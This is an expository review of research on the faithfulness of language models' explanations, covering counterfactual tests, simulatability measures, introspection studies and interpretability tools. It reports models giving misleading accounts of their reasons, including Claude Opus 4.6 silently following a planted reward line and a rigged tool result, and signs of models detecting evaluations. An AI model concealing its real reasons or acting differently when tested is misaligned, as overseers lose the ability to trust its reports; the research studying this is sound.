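Models usually explain their answers with broad ideas, such as a candidate's age or experience, rather than details as small as an inserted word. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the influence of whole concepts. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

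For each concept, the researchers had another language model rewrite the question with that concept changed or removed. If P(a) and Q(a) are again the probabilities of answer a before and after the change, the concept's effect is

Σₐ Q(a) log [Q(a) / P(a)]

averaged over the altered versions. Swapping the genders in the nursing example has an effect of about 0.42 on this measure. The researchers then correlated the effects of the concepts with how often the explanations cited them.

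One question described a rich man checking an oven's temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements at a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. The results for two models show both kinds of failure:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The men's tasks | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The activity they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
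| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the tasks, which barely affected its answer, and never wealth, which affected it most. It usually declined to choose, and its stated reason was that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, even though the question was just as ambiguous. Safety training may have taught it to avoid judging people by social group without teaching it to give that as the reason.

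GPT-3.5 scored fairly high on faithfulness for this question (0.72), even though it almost never mentioned wealth. The score is a correlation across only three concepts, so citing the tasks was enough to make it high. GPT-3.5 also had the highest score across the 30 questions about social groups (0.75, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). But the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this is poor evidence that the older model explains itself better. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than GPT-4o to hide social bias, which may be worse than hiding the effect of safety training, and a single score doesn't distinguish between the two.

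The scores were lower for medical exam questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question described a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused food. Claude never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer (0.32), but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

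The omission is fairly clear, but the vital signs may still have contributed to the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* objects that many tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. The patient's refusal of food and the vital signs might each have been enough on its own for Claude to choose the same treatment. Removing either one would then have little effect, as with the applicant who had both a high income and a guarantor. To show that a cited factor did nothing, researchers would have to change it in combination with others. Matton and colleagues accept that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

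### Picking the most important factors

An explanation can mislead by leaving out a stronger factor, even if every factor it cites had some effect. *Necessary or Sufficient?* tests this with five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It counts them as eight because it includes GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, a model read a client's profile, recommended one of 13 financial advisors and named the three features of the profile that had influenced it most. In the other task, it rated how risky a prompt was and named the three most important types of risk. The instructions told the model to consider whether changing each feature would change the outcome, and whether that feature alone would determine the outcome.

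The researchers then measured each feature's necessity and sufficiency. They compared these scores with the model's ranking of its three cited features, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship:

| | Advisor recommendation | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses with an uncited feature more necessary than a cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
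| Responses with an uncited feature more sufficient than a cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The high percentages for advisors are weaker evidence against the stated reasons than they seem. Each profile had 18 features, so the test compares the strongest of 15 uncited features with the weakest of three cited ones. On average, the three cited features were about as necessary as the three strongest uncited ones (0.584 compared with 0.561). The lower percentages for risk ratings are also partly due to the set-up, since each prompt contained only three or four types of risk, which left at most one to omit.

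The models named jailbreak attempts (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) more often than any other type of risk that was present, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the rating more. A monitor who relied on the explanations would misjudge what drives the rating.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to cite. With reasoning turned off, 76% of its advisor explanations left out a feature that was more sufficient than one it cited. That share fell to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the features it cited didn't improve as steadily.

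The sufficiency test replaced 17 of the 18 features with "[UNKNOWN]", which produced profiles unlike those of normal clients. For two models, the researchers compared necessity scores using these blanks with scores using realistic replacement values. The scores were lower with blanks, but the features that the models ranked first still had the highest necessity on average, followed by the second and the third, so the general pattern is more credible than any exact score.

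### Inferring the reason from past choices

Another way to find the most important factor is to work it out from many similar decisions. The models in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* chose between two options, such as drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They also named the attribute that mattered most. For each model and theme, the researchers fitted the formula

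log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is the number of levels by which A is ahead on attribute f, and β_f is that attribute's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If A is one level ahead on efficacy and two levels ahead on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2, so safety is the inferred driver.

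The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. The 61.0% figure probably understates how well the models did, because the inferred driver is the attribute that most favours the option the formula predicts. When the prediction is wrong, as it was in about 20% of cases, that attribute favours the option the model rejected, so the model would seldom give it as its reason. If the models never did, the match rate among correctly predicted choices would be about 76%.

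The researchers stress that the inferred driver isn't the ground truth. When two attributes contribute almost equally, it hardly matters which one the model names. Using the options the models actually chose, they found that the named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of the closest cases and 11% of the cases where one attribute contributed clearly more.

They also checked 314 cases where the formula and the stated reason disagreed, by removing each attribute in turn. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. So the formula was usually the better guide, although the named attribute often mattered too. In separate tests with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. Their main failing was misjudging which of several relevant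 factors mattered most. These were fairly small models making artificial choices, and the set-up gave them no reason for choosing that people would disapprove of.

### Explanations that match people better than the model

A model could also do reasonably well on such tasks by naming what people would consider important, without any knowledge of its own decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. When the models picked out the important parts of a text, their choices largely agreed with human judgement but didn't fully follow their own decision process. The paper describes these explanations as the model's "guess", based on its training data. We would expect this if models learn to explain answers from human examples.

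Agreement with an outside standard doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that simple classifiers used for the same tasks. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more words that the classifiers treated as supporting its answer and fewer that they treated as counting against it. But for news articles, removing the most important supporting words lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 84.75%, only slightly below the 85.37% after removing random words. An explanation that cites such words may therefore describe the subject well but reveal little about what DeepSeek-R1 relied on. Patil says that the comparison doesn't measure faithfulness.

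Testing the explanation on the model itself avoids this problem. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to list the words they needed to classify a text. They then hid those words and asked the model to classify the text again in a new conversation, where it could answer "unknown". In other tests, the model hid the words itself or wrote a counterfactual. For film reviews, counterfactuals did best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and hidden words for Falcon 40B.

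Madsen and colleagues argue that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. But a pass can also be uninformative. A model that hid the entire review would pass, although the researchers didn't see this happen. In another example, Llama 2 passed by changing a rejected software applicant's biology degree to a computer science degree, an edit it could have guessed from what employers usually want.

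Randl and colleagues found that many counterfactuals fail even this basic check. They solve this by having the model write several varied candidates, testing each one, and keeping one that changes the prediction. This was on average 16 times faster than computing SHAP values. The method works even if the model can't identify the reasons for its own predictions, because the test determines which explanation the user sees.

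## Predicting a model from its explanations

Someone who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to predict what it will do with similar inputs. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by showing it to an observer and checking whether the observer's predictions improve. This property is called simulatability, and researchers can measure it without guessing in advance which hidden influences to look for.

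The observer has to predict answers to other inputs, because an explanation often reveals the answer to the original one, as the vacuum cleaner did in the picture of the painter. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to do this for free-text explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions for each explanation, and asked people what answer the explanation implied. They left out questions for which it didn't imply an answer. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer.

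On yes/no questions about general knowledge, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. That is true, and it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

The precision of explanations had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found them. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.388, so careless rating doesn't explain this. Training a model to write explanations people approve of may therefore do little to improve their precision.

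The 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because an observer who knew only the model's original answer might have done nearly as well.

### The gain from reading an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much the explanation adds. They wanted a replacement for tests that plant hints, because recent models seldom fall for them. According to Mayne and colleagues' own summary of the paper, Anthropic stopped using such a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

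NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A gain of 1 means the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it misleads. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, so its gain is 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%.

The researchers tested 18 models on tasks such as predicting whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. In the six datasets that describe individual people, both cases in a pair were existing entries and differed in at most two features. The seventh consisted of generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models acted as observers, who saw one case with the tested model's answer and predicted that model's answer to the other case, with and without its explanation.

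Mayne and colleagues chose existing entries because artificial edits can produce impossible people. When they changed one concept at a time, using Matton and colleagues' method, they got a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

Averaged across tasks, all 18 models' explanations improved predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. The smallest model had the lowest gain, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Gains also differed widely between tasks. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where the explanations of one mid-sized model, Gemma 3 12B, made predictions worse (−30.4%).

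Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. Some of those observers would presumably have been wrong anyway, so the explanations didn't necessarily cause all these errors.

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude's explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures to harm people, and GPT-5.2's stated that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. Neither explanation mentioned gender, but when the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve and kill the men. A principle of inaction gives the same answer in both versions, so it can't explain why the choice changed.

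The researchers collected only one answer to each version, so chance could explain a single reversal. But overall, inconsistent answers account for only part of the problem. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of 77.8%, because the model sometimes answers differently. The gain from its explanations was much lower, at 35.6%.

When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. So the explanations didn't seem to be mainly hiding social bias. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

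### A model's own explanation or another's

Almost any sensible explanation might help an observer predict the model, even if it isn't true of the model. When the model's answer didn't change, the observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Just reading good reasons for the original answer could make an observer more willing to expect it again.

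To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain with each kind of explanation:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
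| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in sales would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than two years, while Claude's focused on her low pay for her age and education. The related case was a similar woman with a higher degree who had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that this woman would stay, but Claude predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and wrongly when given the other model's.

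The researchers infer that models have privileged access to information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their inputs and outputs. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting it than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain the difference, since the Gemma models answer without any and still had an advantage.

However, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar when they asked models questions about short passages. Reading Llama 3's chain of thought improved an observer's accuracy in predicting its answers to other questions by 24.0 percentage points. The same chain of thought improved accuracy in predicting two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the improvement therefore comes from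 information about the task.

The studies disagree about which explanations help most. Hong and Roth found that chain of thought helped far more than post-hoc explanations, which added only 3 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference, and Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen's explanations to the user helped more than its much longer reasoning. One possible reason is that, in a reading task, an observer can learn from step-by-step reasoning what the passage does and doesn't contain.

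The remaining difference of 2 to 4 points is real, but a model could produce it without observing its own reasoning. The replacement explanations came from models explaining their own answers, and nobody had shown those models how the tested model usually behaves. A model that associates short service with leaving may use that association both when it predicts and when it writes about employees. Mayne and colleagues also mention that models may have learned facts about themselves during training.

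### Can a model know more about itself than an outsider?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar argues that a model's explanations of its own answers are outputs like any other. The model writes each explanation in a new run, so the explanation can't reflect how the model produced the answer unless that run has access to this information. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. They can still help users think critically about an answer, but Sarkar wants chatbots to add a warning that they can't explain their own behaviour.

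This shows that an explanation isn't a record of the earlier run. But the model may still have information that an outsider lacks, because it produces the explanation with the same weights it used in that run. Similarly, someone who has forgotten how they did a sum can do it again and describe the steps.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have such an advantage. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict facts about its own responses, such as the second character of its reply to a prompt, and then trained GPT-4o to predict the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap. GPT-4o likewise predicted itself correctly more often (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%).

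They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%), although this training included no questions about its own behaviour. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model has no special information about its own outputs.

But a model could predict what it would do without knowing why. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer internally and then extract the requested property. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and answer "u". The location-only lender could likewise predict its own decisions by applying its rule to each new application, without any information about which feature the rule uses.

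In the test closest to explanation, a model had to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting itself. It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Two later studies also found little sign of privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to judge claims about how they and each other would behave. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour, and concluded that general ability matters at least as much.

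On the other side, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted themselves better than other models did. This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' result because the other models hadn't learned from examples of the target's behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model can also predict itself better than it predicts another simply because the two models differ.

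The evidence that models have privileged access is better for simple facts about their short answers than for what would change an answer. Larger models might do better, since the two negative results come at least partly from small ones.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal, and it must come from a representation of those states. Simulating an answer meets only the first condition. For someone who wants a true explanation, the first condition seems to matter more, because a model could simulate its answers to several altered inputs and correctly identify what made the difference. But researchers must rule out clues in the input, because Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input could match models' apparent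 reports of their own activations.

A better test of self-explanations would compare them with explanations from an outside model that had studied the target's behaviour. An even stricter version could build on the example of the two lenders. Suppose researchers train two language models only on the 90 of the 100 typical applicants for whom income and location go together. By chance, one learns to use income and the other location, much as the small networks learned either the clock or the pizza method. Both models had the same training data and make the same decisions on it, so an outsider who saw only the data and decisions couldn't tell them apart. If each model correctly named the feature it used, its explanation would have to draw on something inside the model, and Sarkar's conclusion would be wrong. If both cited income, they would probably just be repeating what people usually say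 about loans.

### A false reason that predicts well

A reason may greatly improve prediction without having had any effect on the model. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the location-only lender guesses its decisions and is right 50% of the time. After reading "approved because your income is high", the observer predicts approval for high earners and refusal for everyone else. These predictions are correct for 90 of the 100 typical applicants, so the gain is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, even though the lender ignores income. Every model in Mayne and colleagues' study had an average gain below 0.4.

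If we set income and location independently, so that each of the four combinations is equally common, the false reason loses all its value:

| Stated reason | Accuracy, typical applicants | Gain | Accuracy, independent features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 90% | 0.8 | 50% | 0 |
| Living in the north | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

More generally, if income and location imply the same decision for a share a of applicants, the gain from citing income is 2a − 1, which depends only on how closely income follows location. If the two always implied the same decision, citing income would have a perfect gain of 1, even though it is the false reason.

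Comparing the message with other models' explanations wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake. Another model might approve the same applicant and cite a steady job. If that were less closely related to location than the reason in the lender's message, the lender's explanation would predict its model's decisions better but still be false.

Mayne and colleagues' procedure gives some protection. They kept only one copy of each combination of features and chose related cases with a mix of true outcomes, so common combinations didn't dominate. If we did the same with the lender's two features, each of the four combinations would appear once, and the gain from citing income would fall to 0. But most datasets have many features, and some combinations never occur. The employee data, for instance, contain no executives with low salaries. If a model used only salary, an explanation that cited seniority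 could still predict well, because the data lack the cases that would show the explanation was wrong.

High accuracy on natural cases shows that an explanation contains information about what the model will do on similar cases, but not that the stated factor influenced the answer. An explanation that barely improves an observer's predictions may still be true, because the observer may already know what it says or be unable to use it. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict much from it.

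The type of observer matters too. Language models can "bypass explanations" when they act as observers, according to the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). The paper describes simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is, rather than how faithful it is to the model's internal workings. Hong and Roth also accept that an explanation can improve prediction without matching the model's algorithm.

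Defenders of the principle can reply that users mostly need to predict natural cases. Mayne and colleagues write that explanations are mainly valuable to people for learning how a model generalizes around a given input. A branch manager can predict well from incomes which of next month's applicants the lender will approve. The manager has little reason to care about combinations of features that almost never occur, and a model's behaviour on them may be arbitrary anyway.

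This is a good defence of simulatability as a measure of usefulness, and it gives developers a reason to train models for it. The defence works less well for people who plan to change something. An applicant who moves south with the same high income goes from a common case to a rare one, and the message will wrongly lead them to expect approval. The manager's predictions would also fail in a market where income and location are unrelated.

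Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. They also leave open whether explanations would be as faithful if a model had an incentive to hide its reasons. Such a model could cite an acceptable factor that usually occurs alongside the real one and still score well on natural cases.

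## Stated reasons compared with internal computation

Behavioural tests change a model's input and record its output. They can show that a loan decision depended on location, but not always how the lender got from the location to the decision. For example, Lžičař's table and rule for clock sums give the same answer as each other for every input, and differ only in what happens when someone changes their internals.

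A model's description of its own method raises the same problem. Every correct way of adding 36 and 59 gives 95, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation, and preferably change an intermediate step to see whether the output changes as expected.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

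The researchers found a different method inside the model. They describe it using features, or patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. A parallel path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

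The model needs features for particular pairs of digits because no feature can recognize every sum of 5 in a single step. A feature adds up a contribution from each number, u(a) + v(b), and becomes active if the total is above zero. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] > 0

Together, the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four terms, so at least one of those totals must also be above zero, although neither sum is 5. Looking up 6 and 9 as a pair avoids this problem. People who have memorized the addition table do the same, so Claude's explanation was partly right about the ones digits.

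The researchers traced these paths as follows:

1. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for many of the original model's neurons.
2. They ran the sum and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is called an attribution graph.
3. They removed the parts that contributed little and grouped similar features by hand.
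4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced groups of features, and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

To find out what each feature does, Anthropic's researchers plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they relied on ordinary text alone, they made mistakes, such as taking the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5.

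The best evidence against carrying is that the two paths are largely independent, whereas in the schoolbook method the tens digit depends on the sum of the ones digits. Suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of the sum mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not change the last digit.

Changing the last digit is a weaker test. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Similarly, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where predicting the year means adding 36 to 1959, replacing the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A model that carried the 1 would respond the same way, since 9 + 9 = 18 also leaves a 1 to carry. Swapping in the features for 1 and 2 would be more informative because there would be nothing to carry. The schoolbook method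 would then give 83, while the parallel paths would give 93, the closest number to 92 that ends in 3.

### What the tracing leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the cases they describe are the successes. By one measure, their replacement model also failed to reproduce about 22% of the original model's internal activity. The missing part could in principle include a carrying step. But if that step contributed much to the answer, suppressing the last-digit features should have disturbed the estimate of the sum more than it did.

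Several processes can contribute to one answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas helped produce "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the analysis also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The explanation "because Dallas is in Texas" therefore gives a real cause of the answer but omits the direct connections, which also contributed.

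More than one explanation of a network's internal computation can also fit the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could also match the network's internal states, so checking for a match didn't identify a single explanation.

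Some rival accounts of addition may be compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition in other language models as a version of the clock method that Zhong and colleagues found in small networks, and Anthropic's researchers consider their own features broadly consistent with that description. An account in which Claude carries the 1 is harder to reconcile with the evidence because the two paths are so independent.

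A simplified copy of a model can be misleading even if it fits the original well. Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained networks on tasks such as matching brackets and then simplified their internal states. The simplified versions followed the originals closely on familiar types of input but less closely on new ones. Each version sometimes succeeded on new inputs where the other failed. Anthropic's replacement model carries the same risk, so the most important results are the changes in the original model's output.

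### Why the schoolbook answer fits the training data

Claude's answer is excellent as a justification, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that 95 is correct. People usually explain such a sum this way and rarely write that the total is about 92 and ends in 5, so a model that learned to explain from human text would be likely to give the usual explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way. When the training text contains "36 + 59 = 95", training favours whatever internal process makes "95" more likely. The text doesn't describe that process, so the model could become good at adding and at explaining addition without any connection between the two.

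The answer does no harm if the user only wanted a method for adding numbers. But it would mislead a teacher studying how language models make arithmetic mistakes. The teacher might look for forgotten carries, when a model that works this way could instead get the last digit right and misjudge the size of the sum.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also mislead readers about the order of the model's computation. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. A reader who saw only the finished steps would naturally assume that the value had led to the answer.

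### Turning activations into text

An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for methods meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relied on. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones and found that some methods still highlighted much the same areas, so those methods could not have been showing what the network had learned.

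The lender's justifier would fail a similar check. If we scrambled the lending model's weights, it would still approve some high-income northerners by chance, and the justifier would give them the same reasons as before. Self-explanations are harder to check this way, because scrambling a language model's weights would also destroy its ability to write. Passing the check is only weak evidence that an explanation is true, because a false explanation can also change when the weights do.

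Tools that translate a model's activations into text have a better chance of passing, because their input comes from inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such a tool in these steps:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
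2. A copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new activation ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

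FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable. To keep them in ordinary English, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. Anthropic's announcement of the tool for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

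This improves on learning from human reasons because the training target is now the model's own activation. If the income-only and location-only lenders had different activations, the tool could describe those activations differently even when both lenders made the same decision.

The tool has revealed things that models left out of their answers. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account, showing features for a number ending in 91 while the model was still reading the question.

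In another test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The descriptions of its activations did mention the reward. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

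But the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods.

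### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there is a more basic problem than false details. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it, which need not include what the activation does.

A description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is "the model deciding to soften bad news". If the words are enough to identify the state, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the reconstruction just as accurate. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, it is credited for moving the reconstruction ĥ closer to the original state h, which a false claim could do equally well.

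The location-only lender shows how this could happen. Suppose it is a language model, and its activation records both of the facts it has read about an applicant, high income and living in the north. Consider two possible descriptions:

- "A high-income applicant from the north, approved because of the income."
- "A high-income applicant from the north, approved because of the location."

The description that cites income and the one that cites location both contain everything the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation. If the reconstructor ignores the word after "because of the", both descriptions produce the same error and earn the same reward, although only the one that cites location is true. The reward would then not favor the true reason. Because the verbalizer was first trained to imitate another model's summaries, it might well produce the reason people usually give for loan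 decisions. Changing the income or the location recorded in the activation would show which description is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions to test whether reconstruction favours true ones. On average, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the activation, and true claims are usually the closest. They add that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, whereas a reward for truth should have reduced it. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the test doesn't show whether reconstruction favours true claims about why the model acted.

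In the experiment with even numbers, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changed the model's behaviour, which seems to count against Šekrst and Geld. They accept that the edited word made a difference, but reply that the evidence came from intervening on the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also point out that adding the idea of a penalty may work much like adding it to the prompt. The result shows that the state can influence the choice, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards or something else, such as a representation of the instructions.

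This seems right about the score, and it matters most when researchers have no other way to check a description. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found more signs in evaluations than in ordinary use, and fewer when they made the test scenarios more realistic, even in conversations where the model never mentioned a test. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts would produce the same pattern.

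They go further and say that the descriptions can't be verified in such cases, because nobody can observe what the model believes. That is too pessimistic about finding out what caused the model's behaviour. Researchers could suppress the described state during a test and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the state influenced its behaviour, whether or not we call it a belief. It would be harder to rule out that suppressing the state had also changed something else.

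Šekrst and Geld propose a version of this check that takes little work. Researchers would edit the part of a description about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, they can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and test the claim against the model's behaviour. Until then, Šekrst and Geld want claims about what a state does to be kept separate from the words that identify it and labelled as hypotheses.

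### Training models to report their own computations

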